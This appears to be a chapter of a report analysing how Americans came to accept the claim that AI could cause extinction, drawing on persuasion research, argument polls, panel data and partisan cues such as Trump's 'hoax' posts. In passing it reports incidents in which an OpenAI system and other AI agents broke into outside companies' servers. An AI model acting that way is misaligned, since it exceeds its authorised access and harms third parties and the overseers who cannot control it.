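Denise accepted the AI risk claim on Jacob Coxon's word. She could instead have accepted it by weighing the argument, by drawing a lesson from an AI system that broke into another company's servers, or by adding extinction to her existing complaints about technology companies. A pollster would record the same "yes" in every case, but persuasion researchers would expect some of those answers to be firmer than others.

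### Careful processing and reliance on cues

In 1981 the psychologists Richard Petty, John Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman told students that their university might make everyone pass a comprehensive exam to graduate. Some students heard that the exam could begin the next year, and others heard that it was ten years away. They were given strong or weak arguments for the exam, supposedly from either a high school class or a national commission on education. Students who might have to take the exam responded mainly to the quality of the arguments, while those who would have graduated by then responded mainly to who was making them.

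Petty and Cacioppo developed this into a theory, the *elaboration likelihood model*. People process a message carefully when they have both a reason and the ability to think about it. Otherwise they rely on cues, such as the speaker's expertise or the number of people who agree. The theory predicts that views formed through careful thought will last longer, resist counter-argument better and guide behaviour more than views formed from cues. Attempts to replicate work in this tradition have had mixed results, and people process most real messages partly in each way.

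Extinction by AI seems far off to Denise, so she has little reason to study the question, and she has little background to study it with. Coxon's warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade makes the danger seem closer, which gives her more reason to think about the argument but doesn't make her better able to judge it.

The theory also suggests a way to check whether people are weighing arguments. If they are, good arguments should persuade them more than bad ones.

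### Weighing an argument

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports four polls that the group ran in 2024 with about 570 Americans in total, 500 of them in the largest. Each person estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity. They then read one short argument, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave their estimate again.

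In the largest poll, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points, which is small compared with an average estimate of 24%. If each of the roughly 175 people who changed their estimate had been equally likely to raise or lower it, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 7% of the time. Some of the changes were probably not due to persuasion. People who answered with a slider changed their estimates more in both directions, perhaps because it is hard to select the same number twice.

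One of the eleven arguments was a dummy. AI Impacts introduced it, like the others, as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity, but it said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. People rated it the third most compelling of the eleven. This seems to count against the idea that they were weighing the arguments, although they may have understood the question differently. Someone could easily believe that AI will produce a lot of music, and call the case for that compelling, without thinking it had anything to do with extinction. The dummy also ranked third from bottom at raising people's estimates of the risk, roughly as expected for an irrelevant argument. Individuals' ratings and estimates often didn't match either. One person rated a real argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to zero.

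In the first poll, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument. 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them. Chance alone would produce a split that lopsided only about 1% of the time, so this small poll gives a clearer result than the large one. A short rebuttal was enough to turn a slight push towards worry into a stronger push away from it. But AI Impacts compared separate rounds rather than randomly assigned groups, so something else that changed between rounds may have contributed.

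AI Impacts calls its study "small and scrappy" and did not check it carefully for errors. With about 45 people per argument, the study cannot show which arguments work best. Arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of hand, such as people acquiring catastrophic tools, ranked above those about AI agents with bad goals, but another sample could easily reverse the order. The study is better evidence about how large the persuasive effect is. If a paragraph of argument were enough to convert a typical reader, a sample of 500 people should have shown it, but most of them did not change their views.

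A one-paragraph argument may be too short to change people's minds. A longer discussion, held at Harvard on 11 March 2026, lasted about an hour. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes and then talked for 35 with Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department. Kestin raised objections collected from colleagues, including that language models may be better placed to interpret human goals because they learn from human writing. Audience questions took up the rest. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the answers that 89 of the roughly 180 attendees gave before and after. Their average estimate of the risk rose by 6 points, with the largest changes among those who had known least beforehand.

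| Prior familiarity with the argument | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The newcomers' confidence in their estimates also rose the most, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole audience.

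These groups are tiny. People chose between ranges up to 20 points wide, so a 12-point average rise among 15 newcomers amounts to nine people moving up by about one range each. Only two of the ten self-described experts changed their answers, but ten people are too few to show that knowledgeable people found the event unpersuasive. Attendees also rated their prior familiarity after the event, and an hour of discussion might have changed how much they thought they had known.

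Self-selection matters more. Everyone there had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and the average attendee arrived thinking that catastrophe was about as likely as not. The newcomers were willing to be persuaded, so their 12-point change is weak evidence of how Denise, who would have stayed at home, would respond.

The survey also had no control group, such as a similar audience that answered the same questions before and after a talk on something else. Some attendees may have raised their estimates because they knew what answer the speaker hoped for, though the polling was anonymous. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If those who found Soares unconvincing were more likely to leave early or skip the second survey, the reported average rise is too high.

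Kestin and Soares, the two people on stage, also wrote the study, and Soares heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about extinction for years. This doesn't change the counts, and they acknowledge most of the study's limits, but it is a reason to be careful with their interpretation. People whose estimates rose also tended to become more confident, which Kestin and Soares take as a sign that these people had updated their beliefs. But someone who just found Soares impressive would also have become more confident. Nobody asked the newcomers to explain the argument afterwards, so the event may have produced understanding, shallow acceptance or a mixture of the two.

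Written counterarguments left AI Impacts' respondents less convinced, while the Harvard audience became more convinced despite hearing half an hour of objections, which Soares was there to answer. A reader of AI Impacts' results had suggested printing a reply under each counterargument, and the Harvard event was a rough version of that idea, though with a much friendlier audience.

An early study of media exposure found a rise of about the same size. The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise awareness of existential risks, showed 500 American and Dutch participants news articles or videos about AI risk. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos raised it more than articles did. On average, 40% of participants either moved AI up their list of possible causes of extinction or added it to the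 list. The 40% figure is biased upward, because the Observatory counted every move upward as a success and every move downward as no effect. In AI Impacts' largest poll, 15% of people moved down.

Longer exposure may well persuade more people, which would fit the theory, since an hour gives people more chance to think than a paragraph does. But the two larger rises come from studies that had no control groups and were run by people who wanted to see a rise.

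### Taking someone's word for it

Advocates often cite expert opinion, but in AI Impacts' polls it was the least effective of the eleven arguments at raising respondents' estimates of extinction risk. This is probably because the argument gave 5% as an example of experts' estimates, while the average respondent's estimate was already 24%. A respondent who fully trusted the experts should have lowered their estimate. The result may therefore show people following a cue, and it suggests that using a figure like 5% to alarm the public could have the opposite effect.

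Noah Wilson's pilot study compared expert opinion with other messages. Wilson, in *Effective AI Outreach*, randomly assigned 100 people to read one of four short texts and then asked how the reading had changed their concern. Wilson scored the answers from −1 for "less concerned" to 3 for "much more concerned". The averages were:

- 1.88 for a story in which people gradually lose control of AI
- 1.52 for a summary of experts' warnings
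- 1.36 for an analogy about superintelligence that involves an eight-year-old
- 1.24 for an explanation of why AI systems might take goals literally and seek power

With about 25 readers per text, differences of this size could be chance. If the order is real, the text that came closest to explaining premises 2 and 3 had the least effect. Wilson's main result is that 79% of readers became more concerned, but readers reported this themselves just after reading a text whose purpose was obvious, and a fifth of them were Wilson's friends and family.

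The largest randomised experiments used headlines. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group saw none. The headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The evidence for an effect was weaker on a ten-point scale.

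A headline contains hardly any argument, so people's responses to headlines are probably the best available measure of what a bare warning does. The effect is small, and people still rated an AI catastrophe as less likely than immediate harms such as misinformation and job losses. The headlines did not consistently make them less worried about those harms, which some critics of the extinction argument had feared would happen.

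None of these experiments tested a messenger like Coxon. People tend to find speakers more credible when they argue against their own interests, and Coxon gave up a job at one of the world's most valuable companies. Ghaffary notes in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* that many people had dismissed executives' dire predictions as marketing or as attempts to attract regulation that would favour the executives' own companies. It's harder to attribute those motives to a little-known employee who quits.

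Other insiders agreed with Coxon. More than 1,000 staff at the major AI companies had signed a petition in late July calling for a mechanism to slow development. Common Dreams reported that Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. A voter who relies on cues would notice how many insiders agreed, but might not notice that few gave reasons.

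If people take cues from politicians, the public should divide along the same lines. Senator Sanders wants to ban superintelligence, while President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax". According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI would end humanity. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%. In an ABC, Washington Post and Ipsos poll that autumn, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction, The Pulse of NH reported.

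Other polls found less division. The Blaze reported that in Politico's survey, 17% of voters on each side thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, although left-leaning voters were more likely to see a significant risk (26% against 17%). CBS News found that views on AI in general did not closely follow party. The cues were mixed, since Steve Bannon, a Trump ally, was also calling for federal action. Few Americans thought either party had an advantage in handling AI, according to Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*.

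Politics can shape fear of AI even when parties aren't fighting over extinction. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, modelled the answers of 1,506 people to a German survey from June 2023. Beliefs were more closely tied to ideology among people who saw AI as a risk than among those who saw it as an opportunity. A liberal American might therefore have grown more worried because of Sanders, or because of a broader suspicion of big business that Sanders shares.

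### Reacting to an incident

After OpenAI's system broke into Hugging Face, a careful reader might have considered premises 2 and 3 slightly more likely without changing their estimate of premise 4. Another reader might have concluded only that AI is dangerous. In persuasion theory, the first reaction would be careful processing and the second would be closer to relying on a cue.

Some evidence suggests that people drew the narrower lesson, about hacking rather than extinction. In the ABC poll, more than twice as many people saw a high risk of hacking by AI as saw a high risk of extinction. But without results for the same question from before the summer, we can't tell how much of the worry about hacking came from the break-ins.

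The best evidence would come from an experiment that described a real incident to a random half of its participants, but nobody appears to have published one. That leaves polls from before and after an incident, which show little change. In Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share of Americans who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August 2026 to 39% in September, The Straits Times reported. With fewer than 1,300 people in the September poll, a three-point difference could be sampling error. OpenAI had also made its disclosure in July, so the August figure may already reflect any reaction to it.

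Quinnipiac's comparison covers a longer period, from the end of March to the end of September. In the September poll, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, which Quinnipiac describes as little changed since March. Between the two polls, the break-in occurred, three other companies made similar disclosures, and Coxon resigned. However, the question was about daily life, and a person could be alarmed by a rogue AI system without expecting it to harm them day to day.

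### Extending an existing distrust

Quinnipiac found that 45% of Americans had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies and another 29% had not much. People with this distrust need little evidence to accept the AI risk claim. They already think these leaders would put profit ahead of everyone's safety, and causing extinction would be an extreme case of this.

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) gives the most direct evidence for this route, using a 2023 survey of about 1,100 Americans. People who trusted AI companies more were less supportive of slowing AI down. Each one standard deviation increase in trust went with a 0.27 standard deviation decrease in support. Adding perceived risk to the model reduced this link to 0.14 and eliminated a weaker link between trust and opposition to bans. This is what we would expect if distrust makes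 people see more danger, and seeing more danger makes them want regulation.

We would also see this result if the influence ran the other way, since a person who thinks a product could kill everyone has good reason to distrust whoever is building it. The measures overlap too. One of the three questions about trust in companies was whether AI's creators can control all current and future versions of it. Anyone who accepts the loss-of-control argument should say no, even if they think the companies are well-intentioned.

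Distrust of companies gives people some reason to accept premise 5, the last premise, which is that people will not correct the problem in time. The companies are best placed to correct it, so premise 5 becomes more likely if they hide failures or cut corners on testing. But distrust has no bearing on whether AI systems will have the wrong goals in the first place. A person who accepts the AI risk claim through distrust alone has a reason to believe only part of premise 5 and no reason to believe the others, and may stop worrying if the companies change their management.

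An experiment from the first half of 2026 suggests that even a text about catastrophe may mostly affect people's general opinion of AI. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 100 people excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and other major harms, and kept the data from the 97 who passed a reading test. Afterwards people thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less faith in safety testing. The evidence for both changes was very strong. The data on societal impact were about 147,000 times more probable if opinions had shifted than if they had not. The result was inconclusive for statements about humans losing control.

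The design may explain some of this difference. Hou and colleagues repeated the question about society word for word, but used different statements about loss of control before and after, which adds noise. The analysis also had no comparison group for these 97 people. Another 718 participants read neutral articles, some of which described AI in human terms, as systems that think and make decisions. Describing AI this way made little or no difference to their opinions.

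The strongest evidence against this route is Hoes and Gilardi's factor analysis, which separated existential from immediate risks. That should not happen if fear of extinction is only general dislike of AI. In the Clearer Thinking study, however, one general factor accounted for about half the variation in 16 worries about AI. The two results are compatible if people have a general attitude to AI and also treat extinction as a distinct, less believable danger. Distrust would then make people more willing to accept the AI risk claim but would not be enough to persuade them.

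### Which routes explain the autumn of 2026

It isn't clear that many people changed their minds that autumn. In early October, 62% of voters told Reuters/Ipsos that AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind. That was roughly the same share as in August 2025, according to Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*. In the 14 months between the two polls, AI agents broke into outside systems, researchers resigned, and executives called for a slowdown. Most people who accepted the claim in October had probably accepted it before these events.

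The flat total could hide movement. "Could get out of control" sets a low threshold, so someone whose estimate of the risk rose from 5% to 40% would have said yes both times. Gains among liberals might also have offset losses elsewhere. YouGov's 19-point rise among liberals would add only about five points to a national total if a quarter of adults are liberal, and some of it may have come before August 2025. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious in a poll from 18 to 21 September. The Reuters figures fit better with people taking the risk more seriously than with many more people coming to believe in it.

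Distrust seems to best explain why some people already accepted the claim. It was widespread, is associated with perceived risk in the survey data, and requires no knowledge of how AI works. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, complained to the AP about a government that would allow "these companies to do whatever they want", a complaint that could apply to almost any industry.

Elite cues are the best available explanation for the change in September. The warnings reached a very large audience within days, and they came from people with inside knowledge and something to lose. They also suited an audience that distrusted the industry, since such listeners could accept Coxon's charge that "Neither company is acting responsibly" without further persuasion. Cues also seem to have widened the gap between liberals and conservatives, but that gap grew over three years, so Coxon cannot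 be its main cause.

The incidents probably made the warnings more believable, since people worry more easily about systems escaping control when several have just done so. But the disclosures ran from July into September, when the resignations and the calls for a slowdown also came, and no poll can separate their effects. Without insiders to interpret the incidents, the public might have seen them as more stories about hackers.

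Weighing the argument is the weakest explanation for mass opinion that autumn. A paragraph of the argument hardly changed the views of AI Impacts' respondents, an hour of it changed the views of some volunteers at Harvard, and most of what reached the wider public left it out. The argument may still have mattered a great deal indirectly. Hubinger and others who issued the warnings worked on these problems for a living and had reasons for their beliefs, and millions of people who never heard those reasons took their word for the conclusion.

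## Whether acceptance survives time, counter-argument and party conflict

Denise accepted the AI risk claim because of Coxon's warning, and a belief taken from a cue should be easier to dislodge than one she had reasoned her way to. By the spring of 2027, Coxon may be long out of the news, and Denise may have heard that slowing down would hand the technology to China or that Democrats invented the scare. Political scientists have studied since the 1950s how well opinions like hers last. They found that individuals' answers change a lot over time, even though opinion across the whole public is often stable.

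### Why people change their answers

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse published an analysis of interviews with the same Americans over four years, at intervals of about two years. On a typical policy question, only about thirteen people in twenty took the same side in two successive interviews. Ten in twenty would have done so by tossing a coin. Converse proposed that the public contains two kinds of people: some have a firm opinion and repeat it every time, while the rest have none but politely pick an answer more or less at random. If a share *s* have firm opinions and everyone else tosses a coin, the share who take the same side twice is

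s + (1 − s) / 2

For this to equal thirteen in twenty, *s* must be 30%.

If people without a real opinion answer at random, as the model assumes, their answers should agree as often in interviews four years apart as in interviews two years apart. Real changes of mind would accumulate, so agreement would fall over the longer gap. Converse found that people's first answers predicted their third answers as well as their second answers did. The model fitted almost perfectly for a question about the roles of government and private business in fields such as housing and electric power, on which fewer than 20% of the electorate seemed to have a real opinion, but it fitted other questions less well. People who had shown a prior interest in a subject gave much steadier answers about it, and party loyalty was far steadier than any opinion about policy.

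Extinction by AI is at least as remote from most people's lives as the ownership of power stations. If Converse was right, many of the 73% who told Quinnipiac they were concerned had no opinion on the matter before the pollster asked.

Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, explained the same unsteadiness differently. They argued that most people hold a mix of *considerations*, or reasons for favouring one side of an issue, which often conflict. When asked a question, people average whichever considerations come to mind, and those they have thought about recently come to mind most easily. In interviews from 1987, a teacher emphatically wanted more government spending because of a crisis in education. A month later, the same teacher wanted spending cut because government was too big, and did not mention education. The teacher could have given both answers without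 changing any belief. When interviewers made people stop and think before answering, about three-quarters had mixed feelings on each of three issues.

John Zaller's book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*, also from 1992, proposed that considerations come from messages people receive from politicians and other elites. People accept the messages that do not clash with their existing loyalties, and later sample from what they have accepted.

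Suppose Denise has six reasons to worry about AI, including Coxon's warning and the break-in at Hugging Face, and two reasons not to. If one of the eight comes to mind at random when she is asked, she will say "worried" 75% of the time. Over the winter, advertisements and politicians give her six more reasons not to worry. She forgets nothing and still finds Coxon credible, but only six of her fourteen reasons now favour worry, so she says "worried" about 43% of the time.

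Before the advertisements, Denise would give the same answer in two separate interviews with probability

0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5%

which is close to Converse's thirteen in twenty. So the same unsteady answers could come from a public with no opinions or from one with mixed opinions, and the difference matters to campaigners. Someone who answers at random has nothing to build on, whereas Denise leans towards worry and might lean further if she heard more reasons.

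More thought would make her more consistent by tying her answer more closely to the balance of what she had heard, but it would not protect her original view. If she recalled three considerations each time and went with the majority, she would say "worried" 89% of the time before the advertisements and 38% of the time after them. Understanding the argument could protect her view by letting her reject bad considerations. For example, one of her two original reasons not to worry might be that chatbots make silly mistakes. If she understood premise 2, she would see that this is little comfort about a more capable system with the wrong goals.

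### How a wavering public can be steady

If every American were like Denise before the advertisements, poll after poll would find about 75% of the country worried, although many people would switch sides between polls. Page and Shapiro (1988), in *Democracy, Information, and the Rational Public*, found that national totals were often this stable. They collected 1,128 policy questions that pollsters had put to Americans more than once since 1935. On 58% of them, the total never moved by as much as 6 percentage points. Of the 173 questions asked often enough to detect swings back and forth, only 18% showed any.

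Page and Shapiro argue that collective opinion is sensible as well as stable. Many majorities are lopsided, which would not happen if people answered at random, and they fit together in ways that reflect common values. When collective opinion changes, there is usually an intelligible reason. For example, support for spending on the space programme falls in recessions.

The reply to Converse is that individual wavering mostly cancels out, because for everyone who thinks of a reassuring consideration today, someone else thinks of an alarming one. But this only works if people waver independently of one another. If the six new considerations reach the whole country over the same winter, the national total falls from 75% to 43%, just as Denise's probability does. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that voters' errors tend to be systematic in this way, so they add up instead of cancelling out.

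Uneven knowledge causes a different problem. If uninformed people answer at random and cancel out, the informed minority decides which way the total leans. Althaus argues in *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* that polls can therefore give some groups more weight than others, because political knowledge is scarce and unevenly spread among them. In Bryson Gillette's survey, the people who knew most about AI's abilities were older, better educated and more worried.

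Page and Shapiro acknowledge a third weakness. They found that experts and commentators in the news could shift public opinion a great deal, and they warned that people who address the public do not always tell the truth. Their data could not show how much citizens weigh costs and benefits for themselves and how much they follow opinion leaders. Their account of a rational public depends on honest sources, and an industry with a large advertising budget can change what the public hears.

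### Four years of polls

Trends in opinion about AI look much like the ones Page and Shapiro describe. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) gives the longest series, on how people feel about the increased use of AI in daily life:

| Year | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
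| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

The share who were more concerned rose by 14 points between 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT spread and experts began to warn the public about extinction. That is a large change by historical standards, since nearly half of the significant shifts that Page and Shapiro found were under 10 points. The share then stayed within 2 points of its new level for three years. If the concern had depended on headlines, it should have faded at some point in those years.

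The Pew Research Center (2026) question is about AI in daily life, so someone could be more concerned than excited because of homework cheating. Pew also ran its latest survey from 22 to 28 June, before the disclosures and resignations of the summer and autumn, so the series cannot show whether those events had a lasting effect. The Reuters/Ipsos question about AI getting out of control is closer to the AI risk claim, and its total was just as flat, at about 62% in both August 2025 and October 2026.

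Opinion has been less steady on other questions. In surveys by Gallup and Bentley University, American attitudes to AI became more favorable for two years and then less favorable in 2026. The two trends are compatible, because a person could become more relaxed about AI's ability to drive a car without changing their mind about extinction. But they show that people hold several opinions about AI, which have changed differently over time.

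Stable poll totals also reveal little about whether individuals changed their minds. If 62% of voters say yes in each of two polls, the share who would have said yes both times could be anywhere from 24% to 62%. At the lower end, every voter who said no the first time would have switched to yes, and an equal number would have switched from yes to no. If each voter's two answers were unrelated, about 38% would have said yes both times.

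Pew's surveys show that party differences can change while the national figure barely moves. From 2021 Republicans were more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI, according to Pew's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI*. By June 2025 the gap had closed, with 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats holding that view. The national figure had moved by only 2 points since 2023.

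### Asking the same people twice

Only a panel, which interviews the same people repeatedly, can show whether individuals keep their views. Most polls use a new sample each time. The survey series behind *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) also excluded anyone who had taken part before. Excluding them makes totals from different years easier to compare but prevents researchers from following individuals.

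Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on a panel of 1,241 American adults interviewed between 17 February and 20 March 2026 and again between 16 June and 19 July. Both times, they rated on a five-step scale whether AI's impact on the country over the next ten years would be positive or negative. The correlation between their first and second answers was 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone kept their place relative to everyone else. Their reports of how often they had used AI in the past month were about as consistent, with a correlation of 0.66.

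Converse's two-group model gives a rough way to interpret the 0.64 correlation. If some people repeat a firm opinion, the rest answer at random, and both groups' answers have the same average and spread, the correlation equals the share with firm opinions. That would be nearly two-thirds of the panel, about twice the 30% that fits Converse's typical question. This somewhat overstates the share, because the correlation covers only 1,089 of the 1,241 panel members, apparently leaving out those who were unsure in either interview. If we count them as having no firm opinion, the share falls to 56%.

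This is the best evidence against the idea that public worry about AI is mostly noise, but it has three limits. First, the question was about AI's impact in general, and no published panel appears to track the same people's views on extinction. Second, as Zaller and Feldman point out, we would need at least a third interview to separate random answers from real changes of mind. Third, opinions held steady under a mild test, because the spring was fairly quiet and the second round ended two days before OpenAI disclosed that its system had broken into Hugging Face.

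Opposition to new data centres near people's homes did rise in those months, from 49% to 61%, and the rise was just as large among the people Annenberg surveyed in both rounds. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply* (2026) notes that broader views of AI stayed the same. People can evidently change their minds much faster about a project proposed near their homes than about what they generally expect from the next decade.

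### The argument from competition with China

The most common objection to slowing AI down is that China would not slow down too. Unlike most counterarguments, it disputes none of the five premises of the loss-of-control argument, so someone can agree that AI might kill everyone and still oppose a pause. Polls may therefore keep showing high acceptance of the AI risk claim while support for acting on it declines.

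Many Americans seem to worry that AI will harm humans and also think that the United States must develop it faster than China. In the September 2026 CBS News/YouGov poll, most people held each of these views. Very few wanted to stop AI altogether, and more wanted to slow it down.

People can consistently want the United States to slow AI development and stay ahead of China if China is well behind or agrees to slow down too. But in a June survey by the Pew Research Center (2026), more people thought China was ahead than thought the United States was. Among men, 31% put China ahead and 18% the United States, and among women 41% and 7%. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think the United States led, but in both parties more people named China. Anyone who thinks China leads but wants the United States both to slow down and to overtake China either needs an international agreement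 or has not considered these views together.

People rate competing with China on AI as less important than keeping AI under human control when pollsters ask about each separately. In an AP-NORC poll reported by the Los Angeles Times, slightly under half said competing with China was extremely or very important, while eight in ten said the same of human control. Republicans cared more about competition than Democrats did. Stephanie Stewart, the Utah science teacher, could not see why the United States had to do something just because China was doing it.

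These ratings did not require respondents to choose between control and competition, but a senator voting on a pause has to weigh the two, and so do voters once a campaign advertisement sets one against the other. The outcome may depend heavily on which consideration comes up first. Zaller and Feldman describe a Cold War experiment in which 37% of Americans were willing to let communist reporters into the United States. When interviewers first asked whether American reporters should be allowed into Russia, the share rose to 73%, presumably because people then thought about fairness. Support for a pause could likewise differ greatly between a poll that mentions China first and one that mentions extinction first.

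Research on rival ways of presenting the same issue suggests that timing matters outside surveys too. The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman found in experiments that when days or weeks separated two opposing messages, most people gave more weight to the later one. People who had thought carefully about the first message were more likely to stick with it. If AI policy works the same way, a late burst of advertising about China could undo months of warnings among voters like Denise. In AI Impacts' small poll, reading a few counterarguments left people less worried on balance.

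People who understand the loss-of-control argument have a specific reply to the China argument. If nobody can control the most advanced systems, an American system could be as deadly as a Chinese one, and winning the race would not help. Someone who believes that the danger comes from AI in the wrong hands has no such reply and may conclude that the United States should hurry. Quinnipiac found that more Americans fear misuse than fear autonomous machines, so the China argument has a large potential audience. In a more sophisticated version of the argument, a lead over China would give American companies time to make their systems safe before anyone else built dangerous ones. Understanding the loss-of-control argument is not enough to answer this version, which depends on how much time safety work needs and whether companies would stop to do it.

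In Annenberg's first round of interviews, only 5% of people expected AI to have a positive effect on American competition with China, while 43% expected a negative one. Republicans were no more hopeful than Democrats. But 30% were unsure, a larger share than for any other subject Annenberg asked about. People without a settled view are the easiest for a campaign to persuade.

### The hoax posts and the climate precedent

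On 14 September 2026 President Trump wrote six social media posts attacking warnings about AI. He called the idea that AI would destroy the world a hoax, "even wilder" than the "Global Warming Scam", according to Gulf News' *'I am the hoax buster'*. He also argued that the country must not lose the AI race with China. Outlook India's *'Russia, Russia, Russia' Hoax* reports that Trump accused Democrats of promoting the fears. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) adds that Trump claimed that he alone was enough of a guardrail against rogue AI.

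People in AI safety had feared for years that AI might divide the American parties as climate change had. On climate, a voter's party came to predict their view of the science, and national legislation became very hard to pass. If the same happened with AI, one party might oppose every safety measure on principle, and any law the other party passed would last only until that party lost power.

Converse's work suggests how such a division could spread to people who know nothing about AI. Most political arguments are too complicated to spread widely, but in 1960 nearly everyone learned that the Democratic candidate for president was a Catholic, and this affected the votes of even the least informed Protestants and Catholics. "AI doom is a Democratic hoax, like global warming" is almost as short, and loyal Republicans can learn their side's position from it without considering any of the arguments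 about AI risk.

Party conflict also shapes the opinions of well-informed people. Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, looked at the best-informed quarter of registered voters in a 2008 survey. Among those who wanted to pull out of Iraq, 63% favoured government action on global warming, compared with 11% of those who wanted to stay. The war has no bearing on whether carbon dioxide warms the planet, but both parties' supporters had learned which opinions went together, and those who knew most about politics had learned it best. Political knowledge is different from understanding the case for AI risk, but the people most likely to read about AI policy are probably also those who most often hear their party's position on it.

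The polls from 2026 show party gaps of very different sizes:

| Poll | Date | View | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Wisconsin–Madison | July | AI is at least somewhat risky for society | 85% | 84% | 1 |
| Annenberg | June–July | AI's impact on the US will be negative | 41% | 36% | 5 |
| Annenberg | June–July | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 58% | 22 |
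| YouGov | 18–21 September | The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos | Autumn | High risk of human extinction | 40% | 24% | 16 |

The small gaps between the parties before Trump's posts and the large gaps after them don't show that he widened the divide, because the surveys asked different questions. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) counted everyone who saw AI as at least somewhat risky, a category so broad that it included nearly everyone in both parties. The parties were already divided about what to do before the posts. Annenberg found a 24-point gap on regulation in the spring and a 22-point gap two months before the posts. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an equally wide gap on the speed of development from late September.

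Opinion on extinction itself is harder to judge. In a poll from earlier in 2026, reported in YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that some technology would end the human race. So there was a 9-point gap before Trump spoke, though the question covered nuclear weapons as well as AI.

In YouGov's longer series, the gap between liberals and conservatives opened because liberals became more worried about AI, while conservatives hardly changed. This is evidence against a simple conservative backlash. Trump may still have had an effect, because conservatives might also have become more worried if he had echoed the warnings.

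Several things could limit the damage from party conflict. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) asked in the spring whether Kamala Harris would have done better than Trump in eight policy areas. AI regulation divided the parties least, though 73% of Democrats and only 8% of Republicans preferred Harris on it. Labow reports that in late September only 31% of adults approved of Trump's handling of AI, and 39% trusted neither party to do a good job. Trump is therefore unlikely to persuade many people outside the Republican base.

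Republicans have also heard more than one version of the message. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that Trump used "hoax" to mean the claim that everyone would be dead in ten years, according to Truthout's *Describing Himself as a "Hoax Buster," Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns*. A Republican who accepts Johnson's version can dismiss Coxon's timetable and still want the government to keep AI under control.

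Zaller came to think that his 1992 book had overstated the power of elites. Later research by Gabriel Lenz confirmed that people adopt their party leaders' positions, but also showed that they give those positions little weight when they vote. Zaller adds that leaders often follow the public on subjects where they expect voters to feel strongly, even when polls have not yet detected those feelings. In 1963, for example, John F. Kennedy acted on his belief that voters would throw out a president who let South Vietnam fall to communism. If Republican politicians came to believe that their voters would punish them for an AI disaster, the party's position could change from within.

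### Whether partisan pressure could help

In *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, Garrison Lovely (2026) argues that AI safety advocates have worried too much about looking partisan. In Lovely's view, politicians can gain from taking up a popular cause without hurting it. Trump backed down on tariffs and on what Lovely calls the occupation of Minneapolis, both times under intense partisan criticism, because the policies were unpopular and the criticism was costing him support. Partisan attacks on Joe Biden's border policy did not push him to loosen it further. When Senator Sanders came out against Flock surveillance cameras, many conservatives said online that they disliked Sanders but agreed with him.

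Lovely argues that Trump could probably bring about a pause in frontier AI development, and might be the only person whose agreement it strictly requires, but will resist anything that looks bad for the stock market. Lovely concludes that only a great increase in the issue's salience would move Trump. Lovely adds that many of the people with the largest audiences are partisans, and would therefore fund right-wing groups that work on AI risk as well as left-wing ones.

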